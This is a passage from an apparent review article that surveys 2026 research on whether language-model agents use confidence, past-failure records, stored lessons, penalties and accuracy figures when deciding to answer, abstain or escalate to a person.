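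Training on thousands of marked answers is very different from showing an agent nine past jobs, but Xiao and colleagues also tried putting past cases in the prompt. For each answer to be judged, they supplied the five most similar past cases, marked right or wrong. On Llama3.1-8B's answers, these examples raised the AUROC of the larger judge, Qwen3-32B, from 0.833 to 0.862, while a smaller judge's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.805 to 0.785.

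The choice of cases may explain why this record improved discrimination when the record of contracts mostly didn't. A model mainly learns how often it fails from nine unrelated jobs, but it can learn from five similar cases that a particular kind of question is hard. When the invoice agent handles an invoice in a foreign currency, an operator could likewise show it past invoices in that currency. But in the experiment one model judged another's answers, so we don't know whether an agent would use its own record as well. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might differ.

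### Overreacting to contradiction

GPT 4.1 underreacted to failure in the contract experiment, but models can also give too much weight to a sign that they are wrong. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then told each model that a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. They sometimes hid each model's own first answer from it.

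Bayes' rule determines how much a model should adjust its confidence. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, reacted to disagreement about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 36%, and it would switch to the other answer. Its reaction to agreement was only about 1.1 times as strong as it should have been.

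Gemma even reacted to advice that contained no information. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-choice question is no better than chance, so its disagreement should not affect Gemma's answer, but the model switched more often than not when its initial confidence was below 77%.

Seeing its own first answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points, with no new evidence. When an adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it. All of these models are long superseded.

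An outcome that marks an answer wrong also contradicts the agent, so the agent might overreact to one recent failure and become far too cautious. This is only a guess, because Kumaran and colleagues tested disagreement about a single answer, not a history of failures. Their result applies more directly when an agent checks its own work. For example, an invoice agent that can see its first decision may be too reluctant to change it, so the operator might do better to hide that decision during the check.

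### Lessons written from past runs

An agent normally starts each session with no record of its earlier work. Many developers therefore have agents write short lessons after each job, store them and read them before later jobs. A lesson such as "check the currency before approving" can be much more specific than an error rate. Most studies of these stored lessons count completed tasks, so they measure the quality of the results but provide little evidence on whether agents check their work, decline tasks or ask for help more often.

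Remembering lessons from past runs helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM had models do everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as email and payments. Each model wrote lessons from its own training runs and merged the near-duplicates. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of 168 new tasks without the lessons and 89.3% with all 191. When the researchers compressed its lessons into 12 rules, it completed only 82.7%, apparently because most of the value was in lessons that had come up just once.

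A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, improved from 39.9% to 51.2% with all of its lessons, and to 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. The extra gain from selecting is less certain, because Jayaram and colleagues compared the options on the same tasks they used for the final result. GPT-5.5 gained about 3 points, Gemma-4-31B gained 1 and GLM-5 gained nothing. Changes that small may be noise. When the researchers ran DeepSeek twice with the same setup, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse, though the total barely moved.

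A lesson can be wrong even if an agent has drawn it many times. One of DeepSeek's most common lessons was to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the app sent five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and missed the rest. It failed a task it had completed without the lesson. The researchers had to correct the rule by hand, because their system counted how often a lesson had come up but could not check whether it was true.

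### Lessons from bad luck

Sometimes a good decision fails by chance, and an agent that learns from the outcome may abandon it. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this with 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model read about a run in which an agent sensibly chose the more reliable of two tools, but the tool failed because of a temporary error. The model then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model was given the lesson and a log of at least 180 past uses of each tool, and chose a tool for the next run. The better tool had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

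With an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, the models chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time, even though they knew that the better one had just failed. With the lesson, they chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. So the models used the log sensibly when they didn't also read their own advice. If the tools work 87% and 60% of the time, choosing the worse one at that rate raises the failure rate from 13% to about 16%.

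The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading the lesson. In one lesson, Opus wrote that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects, and the other six models showed clear ones (see table).

| Chose the worse tool after a chance failure | Usual lesson | Lesson with a reminder about luck | Lesson from a neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
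| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

Nakayashiki generated the usual lesson by giving the model a published instruction to suggest ways to recover from a failure, so the model tends to give advice even when nothing needs to change. The reminder told the model to judge the decision by what the agent had known at the time. The neutral instruction was the same after successes and failures, and let the model say that nothing needed to change. The neutral instruction worked better on average, though neither it nor the reminder did much for Mistral.

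Some of the switching was defensible. In half of the cases, the log included a statement that failures were independent, so one failure gave no reason to expect another. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in those cases and 18 in the others. Without that statement, a failure could be a reason to suspect that the tool was still broken. But the lesson added no evidence of that, since the model already had information about the failure.

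### Keeping the original runs

A bad lesson can return after it is deleted from an agent's memory, because an agent that follows the lesson repeats the mistake in a new run and may then draw the same lesson from that run. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) had Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B practise simulated household, shopping and science tasks over ten rounds, with different kinds of memory. They found some signs of this cycle, although the evidence is only a correlation.

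Memory usually helped agents in the paper's experiments. Averaged over the three models and three task types, agents without memory succeeded about 41% of the time. Agents that stored rules and summaries succeeded 49% of the time, and those that stored only the original runs and their outcomes succeeded 53.5% of the time. But some combinations did badly. Llama's success rate on household tasks fell from 29% to 7% with an established method that keeps a list of rules.

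The agents that did best, averaging 59.9%, kept the original runs, wrote new guidance for a task when it seemed useful, and discarded the guidance afterwards. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that stored the guidance, to check whether discarding it mattered. Llama succeeded on 55% of household tasks when it discarded the guidance and on 27% when it kept it. Qwen, a much stronger model on these tasks, dropped only from 96% to 93% when it kept the guidance.

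Another option is to keep the lessons but let the agent look up the runs they came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-v4-flash on five sets of simulated tasks. The agent averaged 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with a list of lessons, and 90.2% when it could also open the runs and was told to do so when in doubt. It opened them more often on hard tasks. Results with GLM-5.3-flash followed the same pattern.

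Lee and colleagues also measured how often an agent with memory failed tasks that it could usually solve without it. Because the agent sometimes fails these tasks even without memory, they reran it with no memory for comparison, and it failed 9.7% of them. It failed 6.5% with the list of lessons and 4.5% with access to the original runs. So these lessons made the agent more reliable overall, even though some of them misled it.

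On the crafting and science tasks, lessons from failed runs alone helped the agent more than lessons from successful runs alone, but they also made it fail more of the tasks it could already do. A failed run doesn't show which of its many actions caused the failure, so the agent has to guess, and a wrong guess can rule out a method that works. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run was to avoid a certain procedure, while another lesson was to use it. The agent that had only the lessons avoided the procedure and failed. The agent that could also open the earlier runs saw that the procedure had worked, used it and completed the task.

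## Whether language models act on their own confidence

Telling an agent how often it fails may lower its confidence, but this changes what it does only if its decisions depend on its confidence. The evidence roughly suggests that models use confidence to choose which questions to decline, but hardly raise the confidence they require before answering when the penalty for mistakes grows. This would explain the results of two papers from 2026 that seem to disagree. In one, models went on answering almost every question even when the penalty for a wrong answer was a hundred times the reward for a right one. In the other, altering a model's internal confidence sharply changed how often it declined to answer.

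### Higher penalties, same decisions

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test called RiskEval. A model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets 0 if it abstains. The prompt gives these numbers and asks the model for an answer and its confidence. The researchers varied λ from 0.1 to 100 across runs.

If the model's probability of being right is c, answering earns on average

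c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ = c(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer only when this is at least 0, which means

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 9% for λ = 0.1, 50% for λ = 1, 91% for λ = 10 and 99% for λ = 100. This is the invoice rule with C/L = 1/(1 + λ), because abstaining gives up the 1 point that a right answer would have earned, and a wrong answer leaves the model 1 + λ points worse off than a right one. With λ = 9, the model should answer when it is at least 90% sure, the same threshold as the invoice agent's.

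Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths). The models barely changed how often they abstained as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, and they answered nearly everything even at the highest penalties. Their stated confidence didn't change either, but that is correct, since a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

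On the science questions, GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged 68% and was fairly well calibrated, with an error of 9 percentage points. At penalties of 10 or more, it needed to be at least 91% sure to justify answering. Given its stated confidence, it should have abstained almost every time, but its decisions agreed with that confidence in only 0.5% of cases.

The researchers also told the models to decide based on their confidence and to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this made almost no difference.

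### Applying the rule outside the model

Next, Wang and colleagues decided for the models when to abstain, counting an answer as an abstention if its stated confidence was below the threshold. The table shows some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ so that high penalties don't dominate the results.

| Model | Average confidence | Calibration error (points) | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
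| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 58 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 48 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 84 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 47 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 82 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule raised the score of all ten models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. Their figures for this exam don't support the claim that the models "know" this, because the calibration errors were very large, from 47 to 85 points. Even with the rule, every score stayed below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. At these penalties, all ten models would therefore have scored higher if every answer had been discarded, regardless of confidence. The rule helped mainly by reducing the number of answers,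 and it probably helped GPT-5-nano so much because that model's lower confidence led the rule to discard nearly all of its answers.

The claim holds up better on the science questions. Four of the ten models, including GPT-5-nano, had calibration errors below 10 points there, so when they failed to abstain, they were failing to use a decent estimate. The rule saved them from large losses at high penalties, but their scores were still practically zero, between 0.000 and 0.007. On the school maths, the models were nearly always right, so there was little to fix, and the rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score because the model was underconfident.

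The prompt may also have discouraged abstention. It included an option to abstain, but followed it with "provide your best answer in your own words", which a model could reasonably read as requiring an answer. The answer also had to come before the confidence rating, so a model that didn't reason first had probably committed to answering before it gave a rating.

### Changing a model's confidence directly

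*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, presents evidence that models' confidence does affect their decisions. Its experiment had four phases and used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B had to answer with a single number, mostly without any room to reason.

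The researchers first measured confidence before telling the models that they could abstain. They took the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option and used a separate set of questions to adjust it to match the model's accuracy. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in this phase.

Kumaran and colleagues then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. They checked whether something else could explain this, such as how often GPT-4o got the question right in repeated runs, how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, or the question's subject. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

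GPT-4o used its confidence to choose which questions to answer, but this improved its accuracy only a little. It got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, about 5 points more than before. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it would have correctly answered about 60% of the questions it declined. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence, so answering only the questions it was most confident about should have raised its accuracy far more.

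The third phase tested whether a model's confidence causes it to answer or abstain. The researchers used Gemma because its weights are public, which gave them access to its internal activity. They recorded this activity on 25 questions where Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and on 25 where the preference was weak, and calculated the average difference between the two sets. Then, as Gemma worked on 500 other questions, they either added this difference to its internal activity to raise its confidence or subtracted it to lower its confidence. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of these questions. At the strongest settings, it abstained on 66.5% when the researchers lowered its confidence and on 7.0% when they raised it.

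This effect is large, but there is a problem with how the researchers defined confidence. They chose the two groups of questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option. The difference between the groups may therefore partly represent an inclination to abstain, and adding that inclination will of course produce abstentions. The same problem affects their estimate that changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, because their measure of those changes includes the probability of choosing the abstain option.

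A later experiment largely avoids this. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, and recorded its internal activity just after it answered, before any mention of abstaining. He took the difference in activity between answers given with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part it shared with answer probabilities. Pushing the model towards low confidence still made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, plausibly because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that a model's internal confidence influences whether it abstains.

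### Stating the threshold

In the last of the four phases, Kumaran and colleagues told the models what confidence threshold to use, varying it from 0 to 100 percent. They prompted each model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to answer only if this estimate was above the threshold. Otherwise it was to output a 5 to request advice from an all-knowing model.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold affected its decisions about as much as its confidence did. But it didn't apply the threshold accurately. According to the statistical model that the researchers fitted to its decisions, GPT-4o abstained half the time when it was 80% confident and the threshold was 46%. If it had followed the instruction exactly, it would always have answered in those cases. An operator who asked GPT-4o to hand over only the cases where it was less than 46% sure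 would have received many that it was 80% sure of.

Gemma's response to the threshold depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the stated threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. They used the paraphrase that worked best, which differs from the original only in small ways, such as "should your confidence be below" in place of "if you are less than". A model that seems unable to follow a threshold may therefore be able to follow it when the prompt is reworded.

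### Confidence as a sign of commitment

Feedback often aims to correct a model's stated confidence, which an operator can easily see. In his later paper, Kumaran asked what stated confidence measures. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence before being told that they could withhold their answers. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Four were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

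A model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The gap was about as large for reasoning models as for other models. There was no reliable gap when answer probabilities were used as the predictor instead.

A gap like this can appear even if stated confidence is an honest estimate of being right. If a model withholds every answer it is less than 70% sure of, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly it predicts whether the answers are right. Kumaran tried to rule this out in the four non-reasoning models by removing the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted whether their answers were right no better than chance (0.49). He concludes that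 stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from any estimate of correctness.

That conclusion goes a little too far. A model might overrate its knowledge of football, for example. It would then state high confidence in its football answers and stand by them, so part of its confidence would predict its decisions without predicting whether its answers were correct. An honest but mistaken estimate therefore produces the same pattern as a separate readiness to commit.

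On either reading, if the invoice agent hands over exactly the invoices it says it is unsure about, the operator can tell that its words and actions agree. This is weak evidence that those are the invoices it would have got wrong. The models in this experiment did withhold wrong answers more often than right ones, by between 5 and 26 percentage points in the reasoning models.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

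An operator can reward abstention instead of raising the penalty for a wrong answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a single prompt that combined such a reward with a requirement to state confidence and five short principles, such as to make no assumptions without evidence. The prompt set the scores at 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for saying "I don't know". If the model abstained, it also had to give its best guess, so the researchers could check whether it had been right to abstain.

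GPT-5 mini answered questions about obscure facts under this prompt and under versions with one element removed.

| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Share of questions answered | Wrong, among those answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three elements | 56% | 36% |
| No payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| No principles | 68% | 42% |
| No stated confidence | 25% | 26% |

Without any of this, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong, so the full prompt made it much more selective. Asking for its confidence seems to have kept it from abstaining too often, since it answered only a quarter of the questions when that request was removed from the full prompt.

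Zong and colleagues report that their prompt separated right answers from wrong ones 28.7% better than an external cut-off on the model's stated confidence, with the same number of questions answered. That figure averages three very different results. The prompt did 78% better than the cut-off with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and 16% better with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 8% worse with GPT-5 mini. A simple external cut-off may well be as good as an elaborate prompt for more capable models.

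The most useful result on penalties comes from tests with extreme payoffs. If a right answer earns R, a wrong one loses β and abstaining earns γ, the model should answer when its probability of being right is at least (β + γ)/(R + β). A reward for abstaining raises this threshold because answering has to beat the reward rather than 0. The table shows the threshold beside what GPT-5 mini did.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
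| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini abstain unless it was almost certain, but its behaviour hardly changed, which agrees with RiskEval. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a large effect. But GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of its right answers, even though a right answer earned only 1 point, so it evidently wasn't calculating which choice would earn more. The reward may have had more effect than the penalty because a large reward directly encourages saying "I don't know", while a large penalty matters only if the model considers how likely it is to be wrong.

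### How far the results conflict

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of models. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, too few to study what drives abstention. Their results therefore describe only models that abstained more readily, whereas most of the models Wang tested rarely abstained with the RiskEval prompt.

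Yet the same model can behave differently from one experiment to another. GPT-5 mini answered nearly everything in RiskEval, but it answered only 29% of Zong and colleagues' questions when they simply told it to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. The questions and the amount of reasoning also differed, but the prompts probably account for a good part of the gap. When Kumaran and colleagues first offered the option to abstain, their prompt strongly encouraged caution, falsely warning that some questions might have no correct answer and adding that "it's better to be safe than sorry". Wang and colleagues tried only two prompts, both of which asked for a best answer. Their conclusion that the models have a deep tendency to answer, which prompting can't easily override, is therefore too strong.

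The two groups also measured confidence differently. RiskEval compares a model's decisions with the confidence it states, while Kumaran and colleagues relied mainly on answer probabilities. In their experiment the two measures were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions might fit its internal confidence even if they don't fit its stated confidence. This could explain some of the mismatches in RiskEval, but it can't easily explain why abstention stayed flat. Whatever the model's real confidence, raising the threshold from 9% to 99% should make it decline every question on which its confidence lies between those values. Abstention could stay flat only if the model was almost certain of nearly every answer, which would be serious overconfidence on an exam where most of its answers were wrong.

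A model can act on its confidence without adjusting its threshold to the stakes. Suppose the invoice agent checks every invoice that it is less than 60% sure of. Its checks depend entirely on its confidence, so lowering that confidence would lead to more checks. But it would check the same invoices whether a mistake cost $50 or $50,000. An experiment like the second and third phases of Kumaran's would show that this agent acts on its confidence, and RiskEval would show that it ignores risk. The contract experiment, in which models' decisions roughly fitted their own estimates of success, can't show whether models adjust their threshold, because a failure cost $1 throughout.

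Models did respond when Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold, but their prompt stated the percentage, whereas in RiskEval a model had to calculate it from the points. The arithmetic is easy for models that can solve graduate science problems, so they probably could have done the calculation but did not attempt it. If so, an operator who wants an agent to be careful with expensive mistakes would do better to write "check the invoice unless you are at least 90% sure" than to give only the cost of a mistake. The operator would still need to test the wording, because Gemma responded very differently to near-identical sentences.

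A fixed threshold also limits the effect of feedback, since lowering a model's confidence changes its decision only if the confidence falls below the threshold. Operators usually can't alter a model's internal activity as Kumaran did, so they have to change its confidence with words, such as an accuracy figure in the prompt. None of these experiments tested whether that works.

### How often current models guess

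The models in these papers are now old or small, and nobody appears to have run RiskEval on the leading models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis does have recent figures on how readily those models guess, from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none is what the company calls the hallucination rate.

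In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of the questions it couldn't answer, and Gemini 4 Carbon on 11%. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Knowing more doesn't make a model less likely to guess. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed this often even though it gave more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. These rates can't be compared with those from before October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy.

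A low guessing rate isn't always better, because a model can achieve one by withholding answers it knows. Readers can work out the trade-off from the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong, which is a guessing rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. The table shows what each model would score per hundred questions under RiskEval's rule.

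| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 66 | 58 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 10 | −152 | 13 |

Claude scores higher than Gemini when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the points for a right one, and Gemini scores higher when the penalty is larger. This comparison assumes that neither model would change its behavior as the penalty changed. Artificial Analysis doesn't vary the penalty, so its results show how willing each model is to guess by default, but not whether it would be more careful if the prompt said that mistakes carried a high penalty.

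## Giving a model an accuracy figure and the cost of a mistake

Including an accuracy figure in the prompt changes what language models do. In the most direct experiment so far, all eight models handed fewer decisions to a person when the stated accuracy was higher. But the models differed widely in how high the accuracy had to be before they acted themselves. The researchers also told two of the models how bad a mistake would be, and both made their best decisions when they could reason first.

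### How eight models responded to an accuracy figure

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models records of real cases and asked them to predict what people had decided: whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated more highly. Each prompt included a figure for that type of case, such as the 91% approval rate mentioned earlier for loan applicants with high credit scores. The model made its prediction, with one sentence of reasoning, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person.

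The researchers took the figure from a decision tree, a simple predictor that sorts cases by a few features, and never told a model how often its own predictions had been wrong. But the figure is related to the model's own error rate. If a model knows nothing else useful about someone in the 91% group, it has about a 91% chance of being right if it predicts approval and about a 9% chance if it predicts rejection. The figure also varied by type of case, so, unlike a single overall error rate, it could help a model pick out the doubtful cases.

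Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, although the fall was not steady for several of them. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
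| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A value over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently bolder or more cautious. GPT-5-mini acted much more readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano, while the large Qwen model was more cautious than the small one.

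These prompts gave no costs for mistakes or escalations, so none of the switching points is wrong in itself. GPT-5-mini's switching point would be right if a mistake cost about twice as much as an escalation, and Llama 4 Maverick's would be right if it cost about 12 times as much. But if an operator told both models that a type of prediction was 70% accurate, GPT-5-mini would act on most of those predictions and Maverick would escalate most of them.

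A model can be cautious even when its estimate of its own accuracy is high. When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, they inferred from Mixtral's escalation rate that it estimated its accuracy at 97%, the highest of the eight models. Yet Mixtral was also one of the two most cautious. Correcting its overconfidence would probably make it escalate even more.

The accuracy figure made little difference when the researchers asked six of the models whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The models escalated between 68% and 98% of these cases with the figure, and between 71% and 100% without it. A model may therefore escalate because of the kind of decision it faces, regardless of the accuracy figure in the prompt.

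### Adding the cost of a mistake

In some runs, the researchers added the sentence "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating." At that ratio, a model should act when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They counted a decision as correct if the model acted when the stated accuracy was above 75% and escalated when it was below. They tested this on two models, with and without extra reasoning.

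| Correct decisions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Figure and cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Figure and reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Figure, cost and reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

(The paper prints Qwen's change from the cost alone as a fall of 1.9 points, but its own percentages give a rise of 1.9.)

Telling Qwen the cost of a mistake and letting it reason each had almost no effect alone, but together they added 17 points. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it acted on cases it should have handed over. GPT-5-mini benefited from each alone, and its 22-point gain from both was only a little more than the sum of the separate gains. One possible reason is that OpenAI doesn't let users switch this model's reasoning off completely, so it could reason a little in every run.

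The models may have improved without applying the number 4. Both had switching points far below 75%, so almost anything that made them more cautious, such as a general warning about mistakes, would have raised their scores. A better test would lower the stated cost of a mistake and see whether the same models escalated less, or give the sentence to an overcautious model such as Llama 3.3 70B, which should then act more often.

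The score also measures only how well a model followed the figure. A model would lose marks for correctly judging that a particular loan application was easier than the figure implied and acting on that judgment. So the experiment is good evidence about decisions, but it doesn't show how much the new decisions would have saved.

### Training a model to do the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers. In each answer, the error rate (100% minus the accuracy given in the prompt) was multiplied by the cost of a mistake relative to an escalation, and the decision was to escalate if the result was more than 1. With an accuracy of 91% and a mistake that costs 20 times as much as an escalation, the result is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so the model should escalate. If a mistake costs 4 times as much, the result is 0.36, so the model should act.

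At least 98% of the trained model's decisions were correct on every dataset and with every wording, across six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The datasets included the film ratings, which the researchers had left out of the training. Because the cost of a mistake varied, this result is much better evidence than the prompting experiment that a model can adjust its decisions to the stakes.

When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the calculation correctly, but with an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. The made-up figure hardly matters at extreme cost ratios. If a mistake costs 50 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 98%, so any accuracy in that range leads the model to escalate. But at a cost ratio of 4 the threshold is 75%, so the same range nearly always leads it to act, and correct decisions fell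 to between 48% and 68%. The training had taught the model to use an accuracy figure but not to estimate one, so an operator would have to keep supplying it.

### Probabilities before a search or a test

An agent can often look something up or run a test before it commits. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied this choice in *Calibrate-Then-Act* by giving agents probability estimates at the start of a task. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model.

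The researchers' simplest task was a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can guess at once or check a box first, but each check multiplies the eventual prize by a fixed discount, such as 0.5, which is stated in the prompt. The model followed the researchers' recommended strategy in 23% of games when it could reason but didn't have the probability that each box held the prize, in 20% when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason, and in 94% when it had the probabilities and could reason.

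The recommended strategy is to guess once a box's probability exceeds the discount, and otherwise to check the likeliest box. With three boxes, this isn't always best. If the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30% and the discount is 0.5, the strategy is to check first, which earns 0.35 on average, while guessing at once earns 0.40. But the model did play much better, since its average winnings also rose, from 0.476 with reasoning alone to 0.625 with reasoning and probabilities.

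In the second task, the researchers came close to telling a model its own error rate. Qwen answered 1,000 questions, many about obscure facts, and could search for a relevant document first. Searching cut the reward for a right answer to between 10% and 65% of its full value. The researchers had already compared the model's stated confidence with its results on other questions, and the two differed by 62 percentage points on average. They used those results to convert each stated confidence into an actual success rate, which they put in the prompt. For example, if the model had been right on only 20% of the questions where it said 90%, the prompt would give its chance of being right as 20%.

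With this figure in the prompt, the model searched more when searching was cheap and less when it was expensive.

| Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions | Searched | Correct | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never searches | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always searches | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Decides for itself, with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Same, with its success rate in the prompt | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

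The last improvement is small enough that it could be due to chance. A large improvement was unlikely because the researchers had only recalibrated the model's stated confidence, which doesn't make it better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

The third task was to read a data file in an unknown format. The agent could test one feature of the format at a time, such as the character that separates the columns, or run its code to see whether it worked. Both reduced the reward. Ding and colleagues trained one agent by trial and error without estimates of the format, and it always tested something before running code, even when running code carried the smaller penalty. They trained a second agent with estimates of the likely format, which a small separate model had made from the file's name. This agent varied its approach with the penalties, and its average reward was 0.268,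 compared with 0.259 for the first agent.

Bad estimates removed this advantage. When the researchers scrambled 40% of the estimates, the average reward fell to 0.251, no better than when they told the agent that all formats were equally likely. When they gave the agent 95% confidence in wrong formats, the reward fell to 0.203. Ding and colleagues describe their method as tolerant of errors in the estimates, which seems generous, since the agent did better with no estimates than with these confidently wrong ones. An error rate measured before an agent's work changed might do similar harm.

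### Stating the threshold in the question

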